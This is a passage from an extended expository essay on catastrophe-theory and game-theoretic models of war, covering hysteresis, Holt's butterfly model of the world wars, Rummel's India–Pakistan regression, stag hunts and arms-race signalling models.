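An election might have the same effect. A challenger can campaign for the policy at the other hump without having crossed the dip, so a change of government could bring a jump that the sitting government would not have made. If so, the Maxwell rule should fit better where elections are frequent and the parties are far apart.

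### People who see the jump coming

Stewart describes experiments that compared the two rules directly, though on perception rather than war. They used a drawing that people can see as either a man's face or a kneeling woman. *Nonlinear modeling of multistable perception* (Poston and Stewart, 1978) had proposed a model of such figures. The idea was to draw a two-dimensional array of versions, biased in different ways towards the man or the woman, that would trace out a whole cusp surface.

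Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy then showed the drawings to British and American students, who rated each on a scale from −5 to 5. When they showed the drawings in random order, a cusp surface fitted the ratings well, and better than any linear model. The surface's position varied little between groups of students.

Next they showed the drawings in sequence, so that the man gradually turned into the woman or the reverse. On the first pass, the students seemed to follow the delay rule and kept seeing the first figure until late in the sequence. On a second pass in the opposite direction, they had typically learned to anticipate the change. They switched close to the Maxwell point, where the two interpretations are equally good, and if anything slightly before it. Stewart suggested that the students at first selected between the two figures at random, then came to make a considered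 judgement based on experience.

The result is suggestive, but Stewart's account doesn't give the number of students or the size of the shift. The second pass also ran in the opposite direction from the first, so learning may not be the only difference between them. The lag on the first pass is better supported, because *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion* (2002) notes that a number of other perception studies have found hysteresis.

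Zeeman predicted that a fish guarding its nest would chase an intruder beyond the distance at which it first attacked. Colgan, Nowell and Stokes (1980), whose work Stewart also describes, tested this by moving a wooden dummy towards and away from the nests of pumpkinseed sunfish in a Canadian lake. The fish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 centimetres and kept attacking until it was about 18 centimetres away. Sunfish are presumably used to defending their nests, so experience does not always remove hysteresis.

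If governments learn as the students did, the war model's predictions change a lot. The table shows when a war would begin and end in the example, with cost fixed at 8. The last row is for a government that sees the whole range of policies but loses 3.3 units of support if it changes course, for instance because doing so breaks a public promise.

| How the government moves | War begins when threat rises to | War ends when threat falls to |
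|---|---|---|
| Delay rule | 10 | 6.75 |
| Maxwell rule | 8 | 8 |
| Full foresight, with a cost of switching | 9 | 6.9 |

Foresight makes the war easier to end, because the threat has to fall much less, but it also makes the war start sooner. Under the delay rule, a conciliatory country keeps making concessions until the threat reaches 10. A government that expects to fight eventually has little reason to wait that long, so foresight removes both the delay and the hysteresis.

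A penalty for switching brings much of the hysteresis back, and this is probably the most realistic case. The students lost nothing by changing their minds about a drawing, whereas a government that starts or ends a war has to mobilise or demobilise, explain itself to voters and deal with allies. The students could also go back through the same sequence immediately, but a government may meet a comparable crisis once in a generation, under different leaders, and has to guess how much support a war or a surrender would have before trying either.

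## Does catastrophe theory explain wars or only redescribe them?

Only about a year after its publication, the war model became a main target in a dispute over catastrophe theory. Two mathematicians, Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, attacked the theory's social and biological applications in *Nature* and elsewhere in 1977 and 1978. They argued that such models only restate that sudden changes happen, rest on ambiguous or far-fetched hypotheses, and get nothing useful from Thom's theorem. They added that better and simpler mathematics was available.

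The replies were just as combative. Poston (1978) wrote in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* that letters to *Nature* had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the critics' article, and that Zahler's answer to them contained new ones. In 1980 T. A. Oliva and C. M. Capdevielle accused the critics of throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Rosser later repeated the phrase and partly agreed. He thought the theory's promoters had exaggerated and sometimes misused it, but that economists had overreacted by dropping it almost completely.

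### What goes into the war model and what comes out

The criticism that the model only redescribes war is about half right. Sudden war follows almost immediately from the model's two assumptions, that opinion splits when threat and cost are both high and that a government moves only in small steps towards greater support. The model explains why governments jump by the unpopularity of the middle ground, but it assumes that unpopularity without explaining it.

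Other results are less obvious. In the illustrative version above, lowering the cost from 8 to 5 reduces the threat that starts a war from 10 to about 5.45, and the threat at which it ends from 6.75 to about 4.66. So the more a war costs, the wider the gap between these two levels of threat. This doesn't follow from the fact that wars start suddenly, and it could turn out to be false.

Stewart answered the charge of mere redescription with the example of Ohm's law. A straight line fitted to the voltage and current measured in one wire adds nothing to the measurements. But straight lines fit other wires too, and the slope is a new quantity, resistance, which researchers can compare across materials and temperatures. Similarly, researchers who recognise a hysteresis loop can ask what makes it wider or narrower.

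Stewart also had examples of catastrophe models that led to something new. The sunfish described above have two boundaries around their nests instead of one, so neighbouring nests can be spaced to leave a lane between them where a passing fish is safe. This idea was new to the field.

A medical example comes closer to what a peacemaker would want. Surgeons treat an overactive thyroid by removing part of the gland, and about a third of patients then develop symptoms of an underactive one. Fritz Seif, at the University of Tübingen, found in 422 measurements that the responsiveness of the pituitary gland fell into two clusters at some hormone levels but not at others. This pattern suggested a cusp, which in turn suggested injecting the hormone thyrotropin until the responsiveness jumped and then stopping. Stewart reports that this worked, so a temporary treatment produced a lasting change, as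 removing fish from a murky lake can.

These cases show that a catastrophe model can do more than redescribe a jump, but in each of them somebody measured the two states. The war model has no units, and Isnard and Zeeman presented their models as "modest examples" that might suggest uses to specialists.

### Measuring threat and cost

The lack of measurement is the most damaging problem for the war model. If a war breaks out when threat seems low, a defender of the model can always say the threat was higher than it looked. No war can count against the model until someone specifies in advance how to measure threat and cost.

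Stewart replied that catastrophe models make social variables neither easier nor harder to measure. This is true, and it means the measurement problem can be solved, but researchers still have to solve it for each model. He conceded that most catastrophe models in social science were speculative, that few had been tested against data, and that many were "off-the-cuff" suggestions by people new to one of the two fields.

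Zeeman's study of disturbances at Gartree prison in 1972 shows how badly measurement can go wrong. It measured the prisoners' tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and their alienation by adding up punishment and segregation. Critics called these measures arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks most of that criticism is valid. Prisoners may ask to see the governor for many reasons, and staff impose segregation. An index of threat built from speeches and troop movements would have similar problems, since a government may make threatening speeches and move troops because it has already decided on war.

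A related weakness is that modellers are free to choose their hypotheses. Isnard and Zeeman assume that opinion divides when the stakes are high, but high stakes could also make compromise more attractive. Zeeman's butterfly model can include a third peak of support, at negotiation. Each assumption produces a different surface, and knowing that wars start suddenly is not enough to choose between them. Surveys taken as a crisis deepened could help by showing whether support for the middle options declines.

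Stewart explains that physicists deduce catastrophes from established equations, while social scientists usually propose them because the behaviour they observe resembles one. That resemblance may be a reason to try a cusp model, but the model still needs separate evidence.

### What the theorem contributes

Two of the mathematical objections that Rosser lists concern the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a potential function, which the French economist Yves Balasko thought economic models rarely have. It also does not allow time to be a control parameter, although many applications treated it as one.

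The missing potential is not a serious problem for the war model, because any smooth rule for how a single quantity moves can be written as movement downhill. It matters more that the theorem holds only locally. Carl Simon, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who contributed to the same 1983 volume as Stewart, thought the shallowest models were those that simply tried to show that one of the standard surfaces, as a whole, described some social phenomenon.

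The theorem is useful to the war model because it shows that if opinion has two humps and one disappears as threat rises, small errors in the support curve will shift the fold without removing it. But it can't show that opinion has two humps, so the critics are right that it provides no evidence about war. They are also right that simpler tools exist, since ordinary algebra was enough to find the folds in the two-rival model above. The folds are still real if the assumptions are true.

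Rosser rejects the claim that catastrophe theory has no practical use. He cites Carl Walters, who used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to study how to get the largest catch without causing a collapse. But the growth and predation of fish are understood well enough for a modeller to derive a fold from them. For war, the nearest equivalent would be a reaction or opinion curve that someone had measured.

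### Two world wars on one surface

Holt, Job and Markus (1978), in *Catastrophe Theory and the Study of War*, applied the theory to historical cases. They wanted to explain why some wars start suddenly and others build up gradually, although the supposed causes of both change smoothly, and how the international system could be at peace at one time and at war at another under similar conditions.

The two world wars seemed hard to explain with a single theory. In Holt's account, World War I began and ended suddenly, while World War II began and ended more smoothly. Historians also give them nearly opposite causes, blaming the first partly on an arms race and tight alliances, and the second partly on loose alliances and the failure of Germany's opponents to rearm vigorously. Holt compared the problem to classifying a killer whale, which looks like a great white shark but is a mammal, like the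 tiger.

The model is a butterfly catastrophe with the level of international violence as its state variable. Its control parameters include the differences between nations' objectives, the level of arms and the tightness of coalitions. Unlike the network models of 1914 discussed later, it treats the state system as a whole and does not represent individual countries. Its data are comparisons instead of measurements; Holt doubted that anyone could put a precise number on the tightness of Europe's alliances, but he was confident they were tighter in 1910 than in 1936.

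A surface with folds can represent both sudden and gradual wars, because violence jumps if conditions cross a fold and rises smoothly if they go around it. The same theory could then explain the two wars by the different paths that arms, alliances and disputes took.

The model allows a war to start either suddenly or gradually, so neither kind of start would contradict it, which weakens the evidence. Holt answered that very few histories of the five variables would have satisfied the mathematics, so the description could easily have failed. That would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed the role and ranking of each variable before looking at the wars. With only two wars and rough rankings, it is hard to tell how much of the fit comes from their choices rather than from history.

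Holt wanted the model to make predictions that could be proved wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl's complaint that social scientists mostly predict only that two quantities are related had impressed him. Almost all quantities are at least slightly related, so better data make such predictions easier to confirm, whereas in physics better data make a theory's predictions harder to satisfy. Holt thought that a catastrophe model's predictions, although qualitative, would be easy to disprove.

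One prediction is surprising enough to be worth testing. When coalitions are tight, major wars should break out over smaller differences at low levels of arms than at high ones. If so, cutting arms in Europe in 1914 while leaving its alliances in place would have made a general war easier to start. The two world wars can't test this, because in Holt's account Europe was tightly allied and heavily armed before the first, and loosely allied and slow to rearm before the second. A test would need crises among states that were tightly allied but lightly armed.

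Other predictions sound more like common sense, as Holt acknowledged. The system should be most peaceful when every nation has a comprehensive treaty with every other, and most violent when no nation has any ally. He also said these conclusions follow necessarily from the mathematics, but they depend just as much on which real condition the modeller assigns to which control.

The main gap in Holt's model is that it describes states of the international system without explaining how the system moves from one to another. It does not explain, for example, why alliances tightened before 1914. Holt acknowledged this gap, writing, "We have posited no dynamic." He planned to work out how the control parameters affect each other, and then how the actions of individual nations change them.

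Holt compared the butterfly catastrophe to Kepler's ellipses, which described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. An ellipse fitted to past sightings of Mars also predicts where Mars will be next month, and the same form fits the other planets. An equivalent test of the butterfly would use the surface fitted to the two world wars, unchanged, to predict how another war began.

### India and Pakistan from 1948 to 1973

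In 1987, the American political scientist R. J. Rummel tested a butterfly model on yearly data. In his theory of conflict, two countries live at peace under mutual expectations, such as who controls which territory. When these expectations form, they fit the balance of the two countries' interests, capabilities and determination. The balance then shifts while the expectations stay the same, and as the gap grows, a minor event can set off a jump into conflict. The conflict establishes a new balance, and new expectations form around it.

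Rummel's state variable was the intensity of one country's conflict behaviour towards the other. His four control parameters were:

- **Power transition:** the shift of power towards the country dissatisfied with the status quo. He took this to be India and used the difference between the two countries' defence spending.
- **Gap:** the mismatch between expectations and power. He estimated how much cooperation to expect from political changes, voting in the United Nations and defence spending, and used the part of actual cooperation that this left unexplained.
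- **Joint freedom:** a combined rating of political freedom in the two countries.
- **Power projection:** their ability to reach each other with force. He set this to zero because they shared a long border.

He took the logarithm of conflict intensity and rescaled it to get a variable Z. The butterfly potential then gave him a regression equation for the change from one year to the next. With p for the power transition, g for the gap and f for joint freedom, it was

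$$Z_{t+1}-Z_t = b_0 + b_1p_t + b_2g_tZ_t + b_3f_tZ_t^2 + b_5Z_t^5 + e_t$$

The b's are coefficients estimated from the data, and e is the part of the change the equation does not explain. Rummel fitted the equation separately to India's behaviour towards Pakistan and Pakistan's towards India, and it explained 42 to 47% of the variance in the yearly change. Some other results also agreed with his theory. Five of the six simple correlations between conflict and its supposed causes had the expected sign, and the gap rose sharply before the wars of 1965 and 1971 and fell steeply after them.

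However, the data contain little of the transition the model describes. The two countries were in conflict from independence in 1947, and Rummel noted that their quieter periods were more like truces than real peace. Of the 52 yearly observations, 26 in each direction, only one lay on the side of the surface that represents stable peace. Rummel did find jumps between the upper and lower layers in the region where both exist, but the model's account of lasting peace and how it breaks down rests almost entirely on the assumed shape of the surface.

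Sussmann and Zahler had warned against this kind of extrapolation, arguing that a modeller can fit some surface to any set of points and so can never verify its overall form from a limited region. Rosser objects that this would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model. His objection holds against their general claim, but their warning applies well to a surface with only one observation on its peaceful side.

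The percentage is also hard to interpret. Rummel had left open which control should be the gap and which the power transition, and the version he preferred explained about 10 to 17% more of the variance than the alternative. Because this compared two versions of the same model, it did not show whether the butterfly model did better than a simpler equation in which conflict drifts back towards its average.

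Such a drift can explain a surprising share of the variance. If you roll a die repeatedly and try to predict the change from each roll to the next, the current roll helps, because after a six the next roll can't be higher and after a one it can't be lower. The current roll explains half the variance in the change, even though the rolls are independent.

Rummel smoothed his data by averaging pairs of neighbouring years. Smoothing the die rolls the same way cuts the share explained by the current value from a half to a quarter. But his equation has four explanatory terms and only about 24 yearly changes to explain in each direction, so it would also fit some of the noise. With three irrelevant terms alongside the current value, the expected fit for the smoothed die rolls is close to 40%.

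This comparison is rough, because Rummel's equation includes Z only multiplied by other conditions or raised to a power. Real conflict also tends to carry over from one year to the next, which leaves less for simple reversion to explain. Still, 42 to 47% is not far above what a series with no second state could produce. A regression like this can also fit well without a fold, because whether it has one depends on the coefficients.

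Measurement errors may have made the fit look better than it was. Rummel took his conflict scores from an existing collection that weighted an accusation at 16 and a war at 102, so seven accusations outweighed a war. He was unhappy with these weights and argued that the real relationship was probably stronger, because such errors add noise. But when a model is fitted to changes from year to year, errors can also make the fit look better. A score that is too high by accident one year will usually fall the next, which looks like a return to equilibrium.

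Smoothing also blurs the order of events, because averaging a war year with the year before it makes the gap appear to start rising earlier than it did. The gap is also calculated from cooperation, so it may partly measure the worsening relations it is supposed to explain.

Rummel recommended testing the model on countries that had experienced both war and solid peace, such as the United States and Japan from 1920 to 1980. He had meant to do this himself, but wrote in 1998 that he had turned to research on mass killing by governments instead.

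### How to test a cusp fairly

Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, argues that many of the negative reactions to catastrophe theory were caused by overly simple applications that were unsuited to statistical testing. A cusp is difficult to test because it can have two typical values under the same conditions, while ordinary regression estimates only one and so averages the two together.

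The statistician Loren Cobb dealt with this by adding random shocks to the movement of the system. Instead of resting at the bottom of a valley, the state then wanders around it and occasionally crosses into another. Over a long period, the share of time it spends at each level settles into a fixed distribution. For the standard cusp and shocks of a suitable size, this distribution is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(ax + \frac{bx^2}{2} - \frac{x^4}{4}\right)$$

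As before, a is the normal factor and b the splitting factor. When a is 0 and b is 3, the distribution has two equal peaks, each about 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. When a is 1 and b is still 3, the upper peak is about 31 times as high as the lower one.

To fit the model, a researcher writes a and b as weighted sums of measured conditions and finds the weights that make the observations most probable. Stewart and Peregoy used a version of Cobb's program to fit a cusp to the students' ratings of the man-or-woman drawings. Rosser describes one of the few attempts in economics, in which Fischer and Jammernegg applied Cobb's method to American unemployment and inflation from 1957 to 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7% for both unemployment and expected inflation. In their account, inflation jumped up in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and then declined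 gradually around the cusp after 1980. A path with several crossings and one detour around the cusp tests much more of the surface than the Indian and Pakistani data did.

A good fit to Cobb's distribution supports bistability but gives little evidence of hysteresis. When a is 1 and b is 3, the lower state is still stable, and a system that started there could stay for a long time. The distribution assigns that state little probability because, over a long enough period, shocks carry the system into the deeper valley wherever it started. To find hysteresis, researchers have to follow the same system while conditions change in one direction and then back, as Stewart and Peregoy did with their sequences of drawings.

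The choice of rival models matters as much as the method. A straight line is easy to beat, because almost any curved relationship will fit better than a line. A logistic curve is a harder rival. With h for hostility, it has the form

$$y = L + \frac{H-L}{1+e^{-s(h-h_0)}}$$

The curve rises from a low level of conflict L to a high level H, and if s is large, the rise around h₀ is steep enough to look like a jump. But each level of hostility has only one level of conflict, so conflict returns to its earlier level if hostility does.

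A third rival assumes that every pair of countries is either friendly or hostile and never changes. A snapshot of many pairs would then show two clusters, much as a cusp would. The 1983 volume compares Cobb's distribution with a mixture of two equal bell curves and notes that the mixture has two peaks only when the averages of the curves are more than two standard deviations apart. Beyond that point, the two models can look alike in a snapshot.

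| Model | Levels of conflict at moderate hostility | When hostility rises and then falls |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | One | Conflict rises and falls steadily along the same path |
| Logistic curve | One | Conflict rises and falls steeply along the same path |
| Two kinds of pairs | Two, but each pair stays at its own | No pair switches |
| Cusp with delay | Two, and the same pair can be at either | Conflict falls at a lower hostility than it rose |

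This is why the statistician Richard Savage thought that single observations of many systems would reveal very little. He wanted repeated observations of the same system under different conditions, each made after it had settled, but he doubted that social institutions often settle. The volume's editors replied that it is enough for the state to respond much faster than the control parameters change. That condition is plausible for diplomatic conflict, which can change within days, but less so for arsenals that take years to build. Arms that simply lag behind hostility will also trace a loop, which is easy to mistake for hysteresis.

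A cusp has more adjustable coefficients than a line or a logistic curve, so it will tend to fit past data better even when it is wrong. A fair comparison would penalise the extra coefficients or, preferably, test all the models on years left out of the fitting. Even if the cusp did best, that would show only that it outperformed the other models tested. Stewart gives the example of four points at the corners of a square. A circle, the square itself and a pair of crossing diagonals all fit them equally well, and we would need more points to choose between them.

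Stewart also suggested trying the methods on invented data whose true form is known. For India and Pakistan, a researcher could easily generate thousands of 26-year series in which conflict only drifts back to an average, smooth them as Rummel did, and fit his equation to each one. If many reached 42%, the original result would be almost no evidence of a second stable state.

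## Why can the same two rational rivals end up either restrained or armed?

Countries in Richardson's model react without stopping to think, whereas game theory assumes that both governments think through their choices and that each knows the other is doing so. Two such governments can still end up either restrained or armed, because the best choice for each depends on what it expects the other to do.

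The standard example is the stag hunt, or assurance game, which comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag. Any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others go hungry. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states that would all like to disarm together but dread being the only one disarmed. Some made-up payoffs for each country show how it works:

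| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a country gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 2 from racing and nothing from restraint. The game therefore has multiple equilibria, meaning more than one set of choices from which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries prefer the equilibrium in which both show restraint.

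Suppose a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p. The expected payoff is then 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that is 60% sure its rival will show restraint should therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help. If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the only equilibrium has both countries racing for 2 each. (Jervis notes that restraint becomes possible again if the same two players meet indefinitely.)

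It can be hard to tell which of the two games a real government is in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built, and the two games differ in how a government ranks that case.

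Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the problem most strongly. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the confidence a country needs that its rival will also restrain itself drops from 2/3 to 1/2. A country that can survive being cheated can wait before acting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to act early.

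### Adding a rule for how rivals adjust

Suppose both countries are restrained and the gain from racing alone slowly rises from 3. At 3.9, restraint is still an equilibrium, but each country must now be about 95% sure that the other will stay restrained. Above 4, restraint is no longer an equilibrium, and both countries race. If the gain from racing alone then returns to 3, both keep racing, because a country that stopped alone would cut its own gain from 2 to 0.

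The game alone doesn't imply hysteresis, although this pattern resembles it. A list of equilibria doesn't describe jumps between outcomes or the effect of past choices. At a gain of 3, the list includes both restraint and racing, whatever happened before. Hysteresis requires the further assumption that each government expects its rival to repeat its last move. With that assumption, multiple equilibria become bistability. The two-rival model with S-shaped reactions doesn't need it, because its equations already specify how arms change from any starting point.

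In this example, lowering the gain from racing alone can never end the race, even if it falls to zero, since neither country is racing alone. The race ends only if racing against a racing rival becomes worse than giving in. Suppose a premium h is added to the payoff from racing, whatever the rival does. A negative h is a penalty, such as sanctions. Restraint is an equilibrium while h is at most 1, and racing is one while h is at least −2. In between, restraint requires a confidence of

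$$p = \frac{2+h}{3}$$

This threshold works like the unstable equilibrium in the two-rival model. It reaches certainty at h = 1, where restraint disappears, and zero at h = −2, where racing does. When the two countries actually switch depends on how they form their expectations:

| What each government does | Racing starts when h rises above | Racing stops when h falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the rival to repeat its last move | 1 | −2 |
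| Settles on the equilibrium that both prefer | 1 | 1 |
| Treats the rival as equally likely to restrain or race | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the first rule produces hysteresis. It is probably the most realistic for rivals who mainly watch each other's shipyards and barracks, because last year's arms are a good guide to this year's. It is less convincing when a new government takes office or the two leaders meet to negotiate.

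The order of moves also matters. If one country moves first and the other sees what it did, the second will answer restraint with restraint. The first country can then get 4 instead of 2, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that this result survives some doubt about the rival's intentions and some risk that the rival misreads the first move. With the payoffs above, taking turns leaves more room for restraint than moving at the same time, as long as the risk of a misreading is below 25%.

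### How a few hawks can unravel restraint

In the models so far, each country knows the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) drop this assumption in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. The two costs are drawn independently from a distribution that both know.

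A government that builds weapons alone gains μ, and one that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses d. Even the highest possible cost of building is below d, so every government would build if it were sure that its rival would. A government whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. These committed hawks are very rare if μ is small enough.

For example, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 10, with μ = 0.5 and d = 12. Only 5% of governments are then hawks, and the chance that neither of the two is a hawk is about 90%. A government that expects its rival to build with probability p will build if its own cost c satisfies

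$$c \le (1-p)\mu + pd$$

With a 5% chance of meeting a hawk, the right-hand side is 1.075, so every government with a cost below that will build. That is about 11% of them. But governments can work this out about each other, so the chance of facing an armed rival is 11% rather than 5%, and the cut-off rises to 1.74. It then rises to 2.50, 3.37 and so on until it passes 10 at the ninth step, and everyone builds. These are steps in the governments' reasoning, not years of rearmament, so the race begins at once.

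Baliga and Sjöström show that restraint unravels completely, however rare the hawks are, if

$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible cost } c$$

where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that at every level of cost, enough governments have lower costs to frighten those at that level into building.

This undercuts the idea that the same two rivals can end up either restrained or armed. When each country knows the other's payoffs, restraint can last because each holds back as long as the other does. Here the hawks make complete restraint impossible, and fear of them rules out partial restraint too. Only the armed equilibrium is left, so the rivals have no restrained state to jump from or return to.

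But this result depends on how uncertain each government is about its rival's cost. If each nearly knows it, the multiplier condition fails and restraint can survive. The condition also fails if low costs are rare enough. Suppose the share of governments with a cost of c or less is (c/10)², with μ and d as before. Then only one government in 400 is a hawk, and the unravelling stops at a cost of 0.53, with about 0.3% of governments building. Universal building is also an equilibrium. A third equilibrium lies between these two, and it is unstable if each side keeps adjusting to the other's last choice.

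The fold also returns in that version. As μ rises, the restrained equilibrium lasts until μ is about 2.68, when roughly 29% of governments would build. Above that value, all of them build. Lowering μ below that value makes the restrained equilibrium possible again, but governments that expect each other to build still have no reason to stop.

### A sharp shift with only one equilibrium

A model with a single equilibrium can still produce something that looks like a jump. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, allowed some governments to have costs above d. These are committed doves, who never build, and they stop the fear from spreading to everyone. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum of $\bar{c}$, the share of governments that build is

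$$\frac{\mu}{\bar{c} - d + \mu}$$

If the maximum cost is 10 and μ is 0.1, 1% of governments are hawks. About 9% of governments build when the loss from being caught unarmed is 9. The share is 17% at a loss of 9.5, 50% at 9.9 and 100% at 10. Raising the loss by about a tenth therefore moves the outcome from about nine in ten governments showing restraint to a certain arms race. With fewer hawks, the share that builds starts to climb at a higher loss and climbs more steeply.

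But as with the logistic curve, there is no hysteresis, because the share falls back to 9% when the loss returns to 9. Rational fear can therefore explain why an arms race starts suddenly, but not why it persists.

### What talk can change

Whatever a government in these models plans to do itself, it wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Such claims may not be believed, but Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still work if governments in the middle of the range have a reason to sound tough.

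In their solution, each government says either "dove" or "hawk" before choosing. Those with the lowest and the highest costs say "dove", and those in between say "hawk". What they do next depends on both messages:

- If both say "hawk", neither builds, because a committed hawk would have said "dove".
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.
- If both say "dove", those with high costs refrain and those with low costs build.

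The governments in the middle care most about matching their rival's choice, and by saying "hawk" they learn exactly what the rival will do. Once they have identified themselves, the governments that say "dove" are mostly peaceful, with a few aggressive ones among them. Fear had spread through the middle group, so separating that group from the others stops it from spreading.

In the example with evenly spread costs, the chance that neither side builds rises from zero without talk to about 43% with it. There is a 27% chance that one side builds while the other stays unarmed. If μ is ten times smaller, the chance that neither builds is about 71%, and it approaches certainty as hawks become rarer still. Talk makes restraint possible again but doesn't guarantee it, because the two governments could also ignore everything they say to each other, and then both still build.

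Peaceful governments accept a risk in this arrangement. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep it.

A provocative statement by an outsider can make conflict more likely even if it changes nobody's payoffs. In the 2011 paper, an extremist in one country, whose taste for conflict is public knowledge, makes such a statement, and both countries become more likely to act aggressively. Neither can safely ignore it, because each expects the other to react. The paper compares this to Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to spark the Second Intifada.

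### Trust and how rivals lose it

If expectations keep an arms race going, ending it requires changing them. Jervis suggested inspections, and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. He also thought that leaders often fail to see how frightening their own arms look to others. In 1949, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed before the Senate that only a country planning aggression need fear the NATO treaty, which implied that any Soviet objection was evidence of such plans.

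The American political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that fear can spread without such blindness. He found that a build-up can rationally make a rival more suspicious, because aggressive states build up too. He later used a two-round game to work out how two peaceful states could reverse this suspicion. The stakes in the first round have to be large enough that an aggressive state would rather cheat at once than pretend to be peaceful, but small enough that a peaceful state dares to cooperate. Kydd concluded that such stakes always exist, however little the two states trust each other at first.

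Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums of money. Some had stag hunt preferences and others had prisoner's dilemma preferences, and nobody knew their partner's type. Peaceful pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But when initial trust was low, they still failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at those stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but these failures are still informative because the experiment was designed to favour cooperation.

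Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how lost trust can become permanent. In their model, two countries take turns moving first, and each thinks only about the current round. Each country remembers everything it has seen, but it doesn't know when the other has misread its moves.

Suppose the two countries play the stag hunt above, each starts with a 30% suspicion that the other is a type that always races, and 10% of restrained moves look like racing. A country moving first will restrain as long as its suspicion is below about 44%. Country A restrains, but B misreads the move. B's suspicion jumps to 81%, so it races, and it races again when its turn comes to move first. A can't tell whether B is aggressive or has misread A's restraint, so its own suspicion rises to 69%, which is high enough that A races too. From then on, both would race whatever their type, so neither learns anything from the other's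 moves and the suspicion never fades.

This memory comes from what each side has rationally learned, so it doesn't require assuming that rivals repeat their last move. A chance misreading starts the conflict while the payoffs stay the same, so the misreading is more like the finger pushing the ruler than the slow tilt.

How the countries escape conflict depends on what each one knows. If A knew that B had misread its move, A would keep showing restraint until B recognized it, and two peaceful countries would eventually cooperate. If each country knew only its rival's latest opening move, the two would try restraint again every eighth round, because a conflict that has had many chances to start by accident is weak evidence of bad intentions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this cycle fits Colombia's repeated civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives.

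### When war comes at a random time

A long peace can end in sudden war without there being two stable states. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), two countries choose how much to arm, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose their arms again in the next period.

The outcome depends on the cost of war. In one example, each period counts half as much as the one before it, and the winner takes half of what the loser would have produced in future. If war costs each country at least half of one period's resources, the two can live in peace without arms. If it costs less than about an eighth, there is an equilibrium in which they fight immediately.

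Between these limits, no fixed level of arms can last. Two unarmed countries would each be tempted to arm and conquer the other. Two heavily armed countries at peace would each be tempted to save money by arming slightly less. The countries therefore vary their arms unpredictably between low levels that invite attack, high levels that make attack worthwhile, and middle levels that deter a strong rival. War breaks out when one country happens to choose a high level while the other chooses a low one. Peace can last for any number of periods and can end without any change in the underlying conditions.

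The model cannot show hysteresis, because Jackson and Morelli consider only strategies that ignore the past. Cheaper weapons can start a race in the two-rival model, but in a version of this model with three levels of arms, making the highest level cheaper makes war less likely, because countries then choose the deterrent level more often.

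## Can a whole system of alliances flip from peace to war?

In 1914, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia brought most of Europe's great powers into war within about a week. To show how that happened, a model must make the relationship between any two countries depend on their relationships with all the others, which models of two rivals or of a single government can't do.

### The enemy of my enemy

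Such models start from structural balance, an idea from social psychology. In 1946 Fritz Heider proposed that people tend to like those who share their attitude to a third person and to dislike those who don't. Cartwright and Harary later turned this into a rule for networks in which every tie is friendly (+1) or hostile (−1). A triangle is balanced if the product of its three ties is positive. Three mutual friends therefore form a balanced triangle, and so do two friends with a common enemy. Three mutual enemies form an unbalanced one, and so do a country and two of its friends who are enemies of each other. According to the theory, unbalanced triangles should change until they balance.

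If every pair of countries has a tie and every triangle is balanced, either all the countries are friends or they form two camps, with friendship inside each and hostility between them. Balance therefore means consistency, not harmony, as Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural balance in complex networks*. A weaker version of the theory also counts a triangle of three mutual enemies as balanced, which allows any number of camps.

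The evidence that states behave this way is mixed. *The 1995-2018 Global Evolution of the Network of Amicable and Hostile Relations* (2020) found that triangles of states tended to become balanced and stay balanced. But *Partitioning signed networks* (2018), which used records of alliances and military disputes, found no steady trend towards balance. It also concluded that research on networks in general favours the weaker version of the theory.

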